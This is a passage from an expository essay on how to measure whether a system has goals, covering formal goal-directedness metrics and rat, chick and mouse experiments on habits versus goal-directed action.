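where *k* is the number of available actions and the sum runs over the system's decisions. The first logarithm is higher when the model gave a higher probability to what the system did. The second is what we would get by guessing at random.

For the mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the best β is ln 2, which makes the model predict the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm is −0.50 for the model and −0.69 for a random guess, so the score is 0.19 out of a possible 0.69. These figures use natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. In bits, the score is 0.28 out of 1. (The light-and-dark mouse's 0.19 is in bits, so the two figures match only by coincidence.)

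We have to fit β because utilities have no natural scale. If we fixed β at 1, the model would predict that the mouse reaches the cheese 88 per cent of the time for utilities of 1 and −1, but 98 per cent of the time for 2 and −2, although both pairs describe the same desire. Fitting β removes this difference.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is zero for a system that acts completely at random, and also for any outcome that the system can't affect, so the lectern scores zero. But β can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the highest possible score. They accept this because the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes this can put a minus sign on the scores of systems that do worse than chance.

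When a task takes several steps, a program starts with a guess at β and works backwards from the last step to calculate what a goal-seeker with that competence would do. It compares the utility this agent would collect with what the real system collects, raises β if the system did better, lowers it if the system did worse, and repeats until the two utilities match. If the goal is unknown, the program can represent the utilities with a neural network and adjust the network as well as β. This search may find a goal that predicts behaviour better than similar goals do but isn't the best overall, so the result is a lower limit on the true score.

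### Trying the measure on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the method in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. It gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else. On each move, with probability 0.3, the wind also blows it one square up.

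One experiment used policies that were optimal except for some random moves. The score for the game's own goal fell from 2.4 nats when 10 per cent of moves were random to 0.20 when half were and 0.008 when 90 per cent were. When the program could choose whichever goal fitted best, the scores were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.09.

In the other experiment, the policies were all optimal but the goal region varied in size:

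| Squares in the goal region | Score for the game's goal (nats) | Score for the best-fitting goal found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal region is easier to reach, so more policies do well and success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The score for the game's goal therefore mostly fell as the region grew. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and we can predict this better by supposing that it wants only those squares. With one goal square, the best-fitting goal that the search found scored lower than the game's goal, presumably because the search converged too early.

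Optimal behaviour scored 37.8 nats with one goal square, but a policy that made a random move one time in ten scored only 2.4. The model of competence probably explains the gap, because it treats serious mistakes as much rarer than minor ones, while a random move can take the agent off the cliff as easily as it can waste a step. The program can account for those falls only by treating the agent as generally incompetent. A system that has the goal can therefore score low because it makes a different kind of mistake from the kind the model predicts.

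### The choice of outcomes and tests

MacDermott and colleagues say that their score depends heavily on which outcomes we consider. Any system that never acts at random has the highest possible score if we count its own actions as outcomes, which is the empty goal again. They exclude this goal by counting only what the actions bring about, such as where the mouse ends up. But if we leave out the outcome the system pursues, its score may be misleadingly low. They conclude that the score measures how much *evidence* of a goal we have found in the outcomes we considered.

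The score also depends on the situations we test. The light-and-dark mouse gets quite different scores for wanting cheese if we change only how often we switch off the light:

| Trials in the dark | "It wants cheese" is right | Gain in bits per trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 95% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 55% | 0.01 |
| All | 50% | 0 |

A patchwork system's average score depends partly on the system and partly on when we observe it. A separate score for each kind of situation is better.

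The measure doesn't separate ends from means. If an action can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as highly for the intermediate state as for the outcome. A mouse that scores well for eating cheese must score at least as well for the positions of mouse and cheese that lead to eating it. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage because we can find signs of a goal without looking far into the future. But we can't use the score to decide whether the mouse wants to be near the cheese or only wants to eat it.

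Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every path is equally useless, so we can't distinguish its search from aimless wandering. MEG gives the mouse a score of zero, but no behaviour could score higher in that grid. A score of zero can therefore mean that the test couldn't have detected the goal. A mouse that runs to the corner where it found cheese yesterday would also score zero, even though it wants cheese.

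They also ask how we could tell whether the mouse wants cheese in general, this piece of cheese or only one of its ingredients. We can test some of these possibilities by changing what is in the maze, but there will always be finer distinctions we haven't tested. They also point out that the measure treats one agent at a time. If two mice each try to anticipate the other, we have to work out what each thinks the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large.

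A goal-directedness score depends on the outcomes, model and tests we choose, so "this mouse has a goal-directedness of 0.19" is incomplete until we say what those choices were. That doesn't make the score a matter of opinion, since anybody who makes the same choices will get the same score.

### Agents and devices

A high score against chance doesn't rule out a habit that predicts just as well. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare goals directly with such rivals. They describe a system as a *device* if they state which action follows each input, and as an *agent* if they state what it is trying to achieve and calculate its actions from that. They begin by giving the two kinds of description equal odds, and then apply Bayes' rule:

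P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the average probability that the agent descriptions assigned to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the same average for the device descriptions. Averaging keeps a large collection of descriptions from scoring higher just because one of them happens to fit.

The test case is a triangle that moves around a maze with four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move based on what is in front of it and its previous move, so about 10¹⁴ different devices are possible. An agent heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. The table gives the length of each description in nats, where lower is better.

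| What the triangle does | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.5 | 92.1 with one goal, 30.3 if the goal can change |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

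A difference of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the direct route to the magenta balloon favours an agent by more than 900 to 1. The triangle that takes almost twice as long as necessary to reach the blue balloon still counts as an agent, because its moves fit the devices even worse than they fit the goal, which they fit rather badly.

The last row shows the opposite problem. The formula gives a 92 per cent probability that the randomly moving triangle is a device, but both descriptions predict its moves worse than chance. Giving each of the four moves an equal probability every time would take only 138.6 nats, fewer than either description needs. We therefore need chance as a baseline too, because a description can beat its rival and still be useless.

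The triangle that changes goals is more relevant to patchwork systems. It looks like a device if agents must keep one goal, but much more like an agent than a device if they may change goals. Orseau and colleagues allow for changes by setting the probability of a new goal at step *t* to 1/(*t* + 1), so a change late in the sequence is improbable and takes many bits to describe.

This wouldn't help with the light-and-dark mouse. If we switch the light on and off at random, its supposed goal changes on about half the trials. By the hundredth trial, each change takes more than six bits to describe, but predicting a turn correctly saves at most one bit. To gain anything from using two goals, we have to tie them to the lighting, so that we can tell which goal to expect from whether the light is on.

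Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative because the result depends on what the observer already knows and can calculate. Their example is a neural network that plays Go without looking ahead. Described as a device, the network is a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is a very short description. The goal description has a smaller advantage for an observer with unlimited computing power, who can turn any agent description into a device description by writing a program that contains the goal and a method for pursuing it. The method adds only a fixed number of bits. To keep the difference between agents and devices large, the measure has to penalise computing time as well as description length.

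### Policies that some reward would produce

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether a policy looks like the product of *some* goal, without trying to find out which. Suppose we produce some policies by choosing every action at random. We produce others by choosing rewards at random and then finding a policy that is nearly the best for those rewards. The goal-directedness of a policy π is

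G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random actions)

They train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into types, to guess how each policy arose. If the two methods are equally common and the classifier gives a 90 per cent probability that a policy came from random rewards, then G is 0.9/0.1, or 9. In another version they reward only a few states, so that doing well requires looking further ahead.

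One test of this used 10,000 small artificial environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue to how goal-directed a policy was rated was how often it chose actions that left the state unchanged. Policies rated as more goal-directed did this less and reached more different states. This makes sense if an agent usually has to move to collect its reward, but an animal that has already reached its goal may have good reason to stay where it is.

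The ratio G is 1 for every policy the light-and-dark mouse could follow, so it can't distinguish between them. If we choose the reward for each arm at random in each of the four kinds of trial, all sixteen possible policies are equally likely to be the best. They are also equally likely if we choose the turns at random. The measure is informative only when rewards link one situation to another, for example because the animal must pass through one to reach the next.

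Xu and Rivera extended the method to a language model by training a classifier on its internal activity. The classifier could distinguish versions trained with feedback on every token (roughly, every word) from versions trained with feedback on only one token. They intended the two kinds of feedback as analogues of plentiful and scarce rewards, but the result directly shows only that the two kinds of training produce detectable differences in internal activity.

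### Allowing for what the system can do

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that we can't judge agency from a system's results without asking what it could have done in other circumstances. For example, a good poker player may lose because of bad cards. Several recent measures therefore compare a system's results with the best it could have achieved.

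*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures an agent's abilities separately, then measures how fully the agent uses them. On its scale, 0 means that the agent does no better than chance and 1 means that it does as well as its abilities allow. If the light-and-dark mouse can't locate the cheese in the dark, its 75 per cent success rate is the best it can achieve, so it scores 1. If it can find the cheese by smell, it could have succeeded every time, so the same 75 per cent earns a score of only 0.5.

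*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses a similar ratio, the intention quotient, but starts from the worst possible policy and not from chance:

(P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

P_π is the probability that the agent reaches the outcome, and the other terms are the lowest and highest probabilities that any available policy could achieve. If the mouse could find the cheese in the dark, it would score 0.75, and a mouse that turned at random would score 0.5. When the best and worst policies have almost the same chance of success, the agent's choices hardly affect the outcome and provide too little evidence to judge what it intended.

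Both ratios need an independent measure of ability. If we conclude that the mouse can't find cheese in the dark just because it doesn't, we guarantee it a perfect score. We could test whether it can by training it to go *away* from the cheese in the dark to get water. If it learns to do so, it knows where the cheese is.

A measure must also allow for false beliefs, like that of the mouse that runs to an empty corner. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) judges an agent's choices against the facts and also against the agent's beliefs, as far as we can read them from its internal states. This method comes closer to Dennett's definition, but an observer who sees only behaviour can't use it.

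### An animal with a hundred rules

So far, we have compared descriptions without counting their length. Suppose an animal has a hundred rules, each for a different situation, which together take it towards food on 95 per cent of its choices. Each choice is between two options. Suppose also that stating the goal of finding food takes 20 bits, that stating the rules takes 1,000 bits, and that the rules predict every choice.

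If we use the goal, we have to correct the 5 per cent of predictions that fail, which takes about 0.286 bits per choice. After *n* choices, our description is 20 + 0.286*n* bits long. The rules take 1,000 bits however long we watch, and a plain list of the choices takes *n* bits.

| Choices observed | Plain list | Goal plus corrections | Hundred rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 23 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 49 | 1,000 |
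| 1,000 | 1,000 | 306 | 1,000 |
| 3,420 | 3,420 | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,884 | 1,000 |

The list is the shortest description of the animal's behaviour up to 28 choices, the goal is shortest from then until about 3,420, and the rules are shortest after that. The animal behaves the same way throughout, and the goal predicts its behaviour equally accurately. So if the shortest description determined whether the animal had a goal, the answer would depend on how long we had watched it.

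None of the animal's rules covers a 101st situation, so the list of rules predicts nothing there. The goal predicts that the animal will go towards the food. This prediction may be wrong, but we can test it. If the animal meets enough new situations, the goal can also remain the shorter description indefinitely. For example, if each new situation occurs only once and the goal is still right 95 per cent of the time, a description based on the rules needs a full bit for every new choice. The goal then stays shorter as long as more than about 29 per cent of choices are new.

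Combining the two descriptions might do better. If the hundred situations are equally common and all the failures happen in five of them, we can say "it goes for food, except in these five situations". Naming the exceptions takes about 33 bits, so the whole description takes 53 bits and predicts every choice. It does better than the plain goal after about 115 choices and is far shorter than the rules. But this works only if the failures depend on the situation. If a rule such as "go to the white door" fails whenever the food happens to be behind the black door, we can't list its failures in advance.

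The combined description is a reasonable context-indexed goal, because one outcome, finding food, covers 95 situations and we list each exception separately. It doesn't explain how the animal works, since we stipulated that the animal has only rules. A mild realist could still say that the animal wants food, provided it keeps finding food in new situations. If its behaviour in those situations is unrelated to food, the description is just a convenient summary of the hundred old rules.

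### What economists do about flexible theories

Economists have a similar problem, because they explain what people buy by preferences that nobody can observe. Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991 that we should subtract from a theory's hit rate the share of possible outcomes that the theory allows:

predictive success = *r* − *a*

Predictive success is *r* − *a*, where *r* is the hit rate and *a* is the area, the share of possible outcomes that the theory allows. Dennett estimated that the intentional stance can eliminate 90 per cent of a chess computer's legal moves, which makes *a* 0.1. If the computer's actual move is among the remaining tenth four times out of five, predictive success is 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7. A theory that allows every move has a hit rate of 1 and an area of 1, so it scores zero. For the light-and-dark mouse, "it wants cheese" scores 0.75 − 0.5, or 0.25, and a correct description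 of both contexts scores 1 − 0.5, or 0.5.

In 2011, Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford applied this measure to a survey of Spanish households' spending. They tested whether each household's purchases were consistent with *some* stable set of preferences. They argued that passing such a test may provide little support for the theory if almost any purchases would pass. Finding some goal that fits an animal's behaviour is unimpressive for the same reason.

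Economists can measure how inconsistent a person's choices are. Suppose a shopper chooses basket A when basket B would have cost 10 per cent less, and on another day chooses B when A would have cost 10 per cent less. The first choice seems to show that she prefers A, and the second that she prefers B. The contradiction disappears if we ignore alternatives that would have saved her 10 per cent or less, so her consistency score is 0.9. Syngjoo Choi and colleagues used such scores in a large experiment with Dutch adults in 2014, and found that people who chose more consistently tended to have more wealth. This is better evidence than a high score alone, because the score predicted something outside the experiment.

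Such a score also depends on how we describe the options. If we describe them as "cheese on the right" and "an empty left arm", the mouse is inconsistent, because it chooses differently when we switch off the light. If we count an arm in the light and the same arm in the dark as different options, the mouse is perfectly consistent, but we no longer expect its choices in the light to predict its choices in the dark.

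Fudenberg and colleagues measure how much of the *predictable* variation a theory captures. They call this completeness:

completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the theory) / (error of a naive guess − lowest achievable error)

A table that gives the best prediction for each combination of known facts provides an estimate of the lowest achievable error. Cumulative prospect theory, a leading theory of risky choice, was 95 per cent complete at predicting how people value lotteries. Its remaining errors were large, but most of them could not have been removed with the same information. The best model tested of how people try to imitate random sequences was only 24 per cent complete.

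For the light-and-dark mouse, a coin toss is wrong half the time, "it wants cheese" is wrong a quarter of the time, and the table that includes the lighting is never wrong. The goal removes half of the errors that the table removes, so it is 50 per cent complete. If we hadn't recorded the lighting, no table could be wrong less than a quarter of the time, and the same goal would be 100 per cent complete. If the baseline were to guess "left" every time instead of tossing a coin, the goal would be no improvement, and its completeness with the lighting recorded would be zero. A completeness figure is therefore useful only when we know the baseline and which facts were recorded.

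A table of the mouse's habits is always 100 per cent complete, and so is the empty goal of doing whatever the mouse does. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which measures how badly a theory fits artificial data. A theory that fits anything isn't restrictive. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead gives a theory a lower score if many of its possible settings fit badly. If we gave equal weight to all sixteen versions of the mouse's empty goal, their predictions would be right half the time on average, and the goal's completeness would fall from 100 per cent to zero.

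The share of patterns a theory allows is an imperfect guide to how informative the theory is. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) objects that two theories can allow the same share even though only one captures a regularity. For example, "the mouse goes left when it sees cheese on the left" allows eight of the sixteen policies, but so does any arbitrary list of eight policies.

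Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, measures fit and flexibility in the same units. He adds the length of the data, as described by the best version of the theory, to a penalty for all the other data the theory could have fitted. In his simulations, two theories of risky choice each had two adjustable parameters, but one was much more flexible. Standard methods that count parameters identified data from the less flexible theory only 48 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for his method. In his reanalysis of an experiment on cooperation, the best theory of Selten's type had positive predictive success but lengthened the description of the data.

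Under Cueva's charge, the empty goal saves nothing if the mouse meets each kind of trial once. The goal could have fitted all sixteen patterns of turns, so the charge is log₂ 16, or 4 bits, the same as a list of the four turns. But if the mouse meets each kind of trial a hundred times, the charge is still 4 bits while the list takes 400, so the empty goal appears to save 396 bits. Repetition shows that the mouse is consistent, which a habit explains as well as a goal does. Each new kind of trial adds another bit to the empty goal's charge.

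### Can we set a threshold?

No fixed level of accuracy can separate systems with goals from systems without them. A 90 per cent threshold would exclude a mouse that always tries to find the cheese but can't see in the dark, and include one that turns left nine times out of ten for no reason. A threshold in bits would have the same fault, because attributing two habits to a system can improve predictions by as many bits as attributing two goals.

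We can set a threshold for a particular purpose. If a wrong guess about where the mouse will go does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, we should rely on the goal we attribute to the mouse only when the resulting guesses are right more than 90 per cent of the time. But this threshold only tells us when to bet on the mouse's behaviour, and it changes with the stakes.

An attributed goal should at least predict behaviour better than chance, but this shows only that the behaviour has a pattern. To find out whether the pattern reflects goals, we have to state the goal, the accompanying beliefs and the rival descriptions in advance, then test cases where their predictions differ. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a theoretical result that supports this approach. Behavioural experiments can in principle identify an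 agent's goal if the agent is optimal, sees everything relevant and copes perfectly with new environments, and if the experimenter can design those environments. Real animals don't meet these conditions, but a designed experiment can still provide evidence for one description over another.

Suppose we put the animal with a hundred rules in ten new situations. The goal gives a probability of 95 per cent to the food, and the rules give it 50 per cent. If the animal goes for the food about as often as the goal predicts, each choice favours the goal by 0.71 bits on average, and after ten choices the odds in its favour are about 140 to 1. If the animal chooses at random, each choice counts against the goal by about 1.2 bits on average, and after ten choices the odds against it are about 4,000 to 1. We would learn more from either result than from another thousand choices in familiar situations.

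A comparison can't rule out a rival description that we haven't thought of, and its result applies only to the kinds of situation we tested. Rivals may also predict equally well in every test we can devise, in which case better measurement won't help us choose between them. McGregor and colleagues showed that there is always some strange attribution that fits, so we also have to decide which rivals are worth considering.

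Blocking the left arm is a good test for the light-and-dark mouse, because the context-indexed goal, the simple desire for cheese and the habit each predict different behaviour. Suppose that each description assigns a probability of 90 per cent to the behaviour it predicts and 5 per cent to each of the other two. If the mouse looks for another way into the left arm, that trial favours the context-indexed goal over either rival by 18 to 1, and a second trial with the same result raises this to 324 to 1. Another 400 trials with the arm open would not change the odds, because all three descriptions predict the same behaviour in those trials.

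## Experiments on animals, people and brains

Blocking the left arm of the maze changes what the mouse has to do to get what it supposedly wants. An experimenter can instead change how much the animal wants the outcome. Psychologists have done this with rats since the early 1980s, and it can reveal differences between animals that behave alike when only observed.

### Spoiling the food

In 1981, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then let the rats eat pellets away from the lever and injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After several pairings, the rats developed an aversion to the pellets and ate fewer of them. Control rats, which had pellets and illness at separate times, did not develop the aversion. All the rats then went back to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets. Balleine,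 Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) recount in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that the rats with the aversion pressed less than the controls.

To check whether the illness had just made the rats sluggish or made them dislike the box, Adams and Dickinson also gave them a different food from time to time, regardless of what they did. Rats made ill after eating the food they had worked for pressed less than rats made ill after eating the free food. Pressing therefore depended on the value of the particular outcome it had produced.

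The lever has to deliver nothing during the test. Suppose pressing is only a habit strengthened by earlier rewards. The illness happened away from the lever, so it can't have weakened the habit, and the rat should press as before. But if the lever still delivered pellets, each press would bring a nasty taste, which could weaken even a habit within minutes. The rat would then press less whether or not it had connected the lever with the pellets beforehand.

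In *Stimulus control of habits*, a 2023 study, rats learned to press one lever for pellets after one signal and another lever after a different signal. When the levers delivered nothing, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed the correct lever about as much as the other rats. When the levers delivered pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. An experimenter who had run only the rewarded test would have concluded that these rats were pressing to get pellets.

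### Two actions for one reward

A rat that has been ill once after drinking sugar water may keep working for it until the rat tastes it again. Balleine and Dickinson found in 1991 that a single pairing of sucrose with illness reduced lever pressing only if the rats tasted the sucrose again before the test. They proposed that the illness leaves a hidden link in the rat, and that the rat discovers it dislikes sucrose only when it next drinks some. Robert Rescorla then reported that rats pressed less even without a second taste.

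Balleine and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how close the action was to the food. They trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half did the reverse. The rats worked for water at first, and then for sugar water in a single half-hour session. Eight received lithium chloride straight afterwards. The other eight received it six hours later, when it should no longer have put them off the sugar. Both groups had worked at nearly the same rate during the session, performing the first action five or six times a minute and the second six or seven times.

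In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats that had been ill right after the session performed the later action less than the other group, but the earlier action just as much. In a further experiment, every rat was ill right after the session, and half then tasted the sugar water again. That taste reduced the earlier action but did not affect the later one.

Whether a rat still appears to want sugar water after being ill depends on whether we look at its chain pulling or at its lever pressing a second or two later. Balleine and colleagues infer that two processes are involved. The expectation of food directly drives actions close to the food, much as the sound of a bell made Pavlov's dogs salivate, while actions further away depend on the value the rat has learned to place on the reward by tasting it.

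Someone using the intentional stance could say that the rat doesn't know yet that it no longer likes sugar water, like a person who was sick after eating prawns and only discovers at the next party that they no longer like them. That would explain why the rat still pulls the chain, which is the earlier action. But then it should also keep pressing the lever, which is the later action, and it doesn't. To keep this explanation, we would have to say that the rat knows something when it gets to the lever that it didn't know when it pulled the chain.

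### Practice and habit

Adams reported in 1982 that the result also depends on how much practice the rats have had. Once he had spoiled the food, rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less. Rats that had earned 500 rewards pressed about as often as their controls, although they too refused the food. Psychologists call a press goal-directed if it depends on the value of its outcome, and call the well-practised press a habit.

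Practice doesn't always have this effect. Rescorla and Colwill (1985), in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, reported the opposite of what Adams had found. Dickinson later suggested that a rat pressing at a high and steady rate rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press, so it gradually loses track of the fact that the food depends on pressing. This may help to reconcile these results. If he is right, the number of rewards matters less than whether the animal keeps experiencing the difference its action makes.

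His explanation also fits the well-known finding that interval schedules produce habits much more readily than ratio schedules. On a ratio schedule, the lever delivers a reward after a certain number of presses, so a rat that presses twice as fast gets about twice as much. On an interval schedule, the lever delivers a reward for the first press after a certain time has passed, so pressing more often gets the rat almost nothing extra.

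A habit isn't necessarily permanent either. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, a 2021 review, Mark Bouton and colleagues gave rats long training in pressing a lever on an interval schedule, with either grain or sucrose pellets as the reward. In one extra session, half of the rats unexpectedly received the other kind of pellet. The experimenters then paired the original pellets with illness. The rats that had never been switched kept pressing, but those that had been switched pressed less. A single session with the other pellets can't have taught them that the lever used to produce the original ones, so they must have retained some connection between the lever and the original pellets while it had no visible effect on their behavior.

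### A belief and a desire

Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson argued in 1990 that an animal's action should be explained in terms of beliefs and desires only if it meets two criteria. According to *GOALIATH*, a more recent theory of goal-directed behaviour, the belief criterion requires evidence that the animal knows how its behaviour is related to the outcome, and the desire criterion requires evidence that it wants the outcome. Experimenters test for the desire with outcome devaluation, and for the belief by changing what the action does and seeing whether the animal adjusts.

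Heyes and Dickinson's example of failure is a chick walking towards its food, which looks like a clear case of pursuing a goal. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested forty hungry young chicks in a narrow alley with a familiar food cup. A motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For half of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. If such a chick stood *d* centimetres from the cup and walked *x* centimetres towards it, the cup retreated by 2*x*, so the distance grew to *d* + *x*. These chicks could reach the food only by walking away from it and letting the cup catch up. For the other chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking twice the usual distance. For half of each group, all the visible surroundings moved with the cup.

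| What moved | Distance moved, compared with the chick | Trials on which chicks reached the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Cup and surroundings | Half as far | 94% |
| Cup and surroundings | Twice as far | 22% |
| Cup only | Half as far | 99% |
| Cup only | Twice as far | 35% |

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, and most of those in the reversed alley kept driving the cup away by chasing it. When Hershberger switched off the motor, every group reached the food on at least 96 per cent of trials.

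We should credit the chick with knowing how the cup moves, according to Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs, because where its food goes when it walks matters a great deal to a hungry chick, and a hundred trials gave it ample opportunity to learn this. We would therefore expect the chick to walk the other way, but it mostly doesn't.

But applying the intentional stance another way predicts the chase very well. Like McGregor and Chrisley's physicist, we can ask what would have succeeded in the chick's typical surroundings. In an ordinary farmyard, walking towards food brings it closer. If we attribute to the chicks a desire for food and an unshakeable belief that the alley works like a farmyard, we predict exactly what they did. Hershberger also attributed intentions to the chicks. He concluded that a chick selects what it wants to see grow larger in its view, and that its legs then move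 automatically to reduce the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. In the reversed alley, the same mechanism increases that difference.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff offered another defence of the chicks. They argued that reaching the cup about 30 per cent of the time might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching food is how to get it. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, answer with a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming. They made pecking the signal cancel the food. The pigeon pecked, got no food, and gradually stopped. When food followed the signal again, the pigeon went back to pecking. It completed two of these cycles in forty trials. If it had believed that pecking brought food, the meals it received without pecking should have weakened the belief, but they revived the pecking instead.

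This is a strong argument about the pigeon, but the chicks are harder to interpret. When only the cup moved, the chicks first improved by heading for shiny tape that marked where they would meet the cup. Then they got worse, because they began to turn towards the cup too early and chased it off. That resembles the pigeon's relapse. Hershberger attributes the chicks' decline to a conflict between two intentions, to be at the tape and to be at the cup.

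One chick in the hardest condition reached the food on 54 of its last 60 trials. It moved sideways with its head up, watching the tape on the wall, and lowered its head only when the tape was straight in front of it. If it lowered its head at the wrong moment, it chased the cup like the others, but it soon gave up and went back to sidestepping. It succeeded only by keeping its approach response switched off and hadn't corrected that response, though we could still say that it wanted food and had found an unusual way to get it. That is what we would look for in a mouse with a blocked arm.

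Heyes and Dickinson accept that no single experiment can prove that an animal lacks a belief or a desire, because the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. For example, a rat that is thirsty and no longer hungry changes how hard it works for sugar water only if it has previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Someone who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that a rat without that experience was acting from habit. Heyes and Dickinson object that users of the intentional stance can always find an excuse of this kind. In normal surroundings, evolution makes even mindless behaviour look sensible, so they think we can distinguish it from behaviour based on beliefs and desires only where the usual relation between action and outcome doesn't hold.

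### The same lever press in different hands

Lesion studies suggest that different brain regions support goal-directed and habitual lever pressing. In *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats*, Killcross and Coutureau (2003) damaged either the prelimbic or the infralimbic cortex, two neighbouring regions at the front of the rat brain. They then tested, after both brief and extended training, whether the rats' pressing depended on the value of the reward.

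| Rats | Limited training | Extended training |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | Depends on value | Doesn't |
| Prelimbic damage | Doesn't | Doesn't |
| Infralimbic damage | Depends on value | Depends on value |

Among heavily trained rats, those with infralimbic damage were *more* sensitive to the reward's value than undamaged ones, which suggests that the damage did more than make the brain work less well. Killcross and Coutureau concluded that the prelimbic region supports voluntary action and that the infralimbic region allows practice to override it. However, *Investigating habits*, a 2014 review, points out that the rats with infralimbic damage pressed more than usual for the reward they still liked, but not less than usual for the one the experimenters had devalued. A rat that had simply stopped wanting the devalued reward ought to have pressed less for it.

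Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, studied a region deeper in the brain that is involved in producing movement. They trained rats to press a lever for sucrose on interval schedules, which encourage habits, and then gave some of them an aversion to the sucrose. Of these, the rats that had surgery but no brain damage kept pressing, while those with damage to the dorsolateral striatum pressed less. Both groups had learned to avoid drinking the sucrose, so the damage hadn't just made the aversion stronger. Damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum didn't have the same effect.

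Yin and colleagues damaged the brain before training, so the rats might never have formed a habit. In *Opposing roles for striatonigral and striatopallidal neurons in dorsolateral striatum*, from 2021, mice formed one first. After training on an interval schedule, they pressed a lever for pellets even when they had just eaten their fill. When a drug temporarily suppressed activity in part of the dorsolateral striatum, they pressed less, but only if they were already full of pellets. The habit had been controlling the lever press, but the mice could still act on the pellets' current value.

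The result closest to the light-and-dark mouse comes from *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions*, published in 2013. Each mouse learned to press a lever for food in two contexts, on a ratio schedule in one and on an interval schedule in the other. After eating their fill of the food, the mice pressed less in the ratio context but about as much as before in the interval context. The evidence for this difference between contexts was borderline (*p* = 0.05). Mice with damage to part of the premotor cortex pressed out of habit in both contexts.

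A healthy mouse in that experiment seems to act for the sake of the food in one place and out of habit in the other, though the movement is the same. Before the test, "it wants the food" predicted its behaviour in both places. We could test the mouse in the maze the same way. We would make it ill after it ate cheese in its home cage, then put it in the maze and remove it as soon as it chose an arm, before it could taste anything. If it became reluctant to run to the cheese in the light but turned left as readily as before in the dark, we would have good evidence that it wanted cheese only in the light, or at least that only the light mechanism used the desire.

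The philosopher Hurley had already argued in *Making sense of animals* that animals can live on "islands of practical rationality", meaning that an animal can have its own reasons for acting in one context without being able to use them in others. She requires that the animal be able to make mistakes and that its reasons cohere to some extent, but not that it can combine any piece of information with any other. The mouse's pressing in the ratio context may be such an island.

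However, these animals may not be patchworks in the strict sense, because their policies may not be independent. Heavily trained rats recovered their sensitivity to the reward after one surprise, and mice recovered theirs when a drug quietened one brain region. In *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding*, Barker, Glen and colleagues (2018) used light to silence cells in the infralimbic cortex just as mice pressed a lever out of habit. The mice became sensitive again to whether pressing affected the reward. It looks as though they knew about the outcome all along, but something kept that knowledge from guiding the press. We can't tell from these experiments whether a controller chooses between habit and goal or the two simply compete and the stronger one wins.

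### Do people form habits in the laboratory?

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues looked for the same results in people. They had volunteers press buttons on an interval schedule to earn two kinds of snack, for either one day or three. The volunteers then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it, and pressed the buttons again without receiving any snacks. Those trained for one day pressed less for the snack they were sick of, while those trained for three days pressed about as much for it as for the other.

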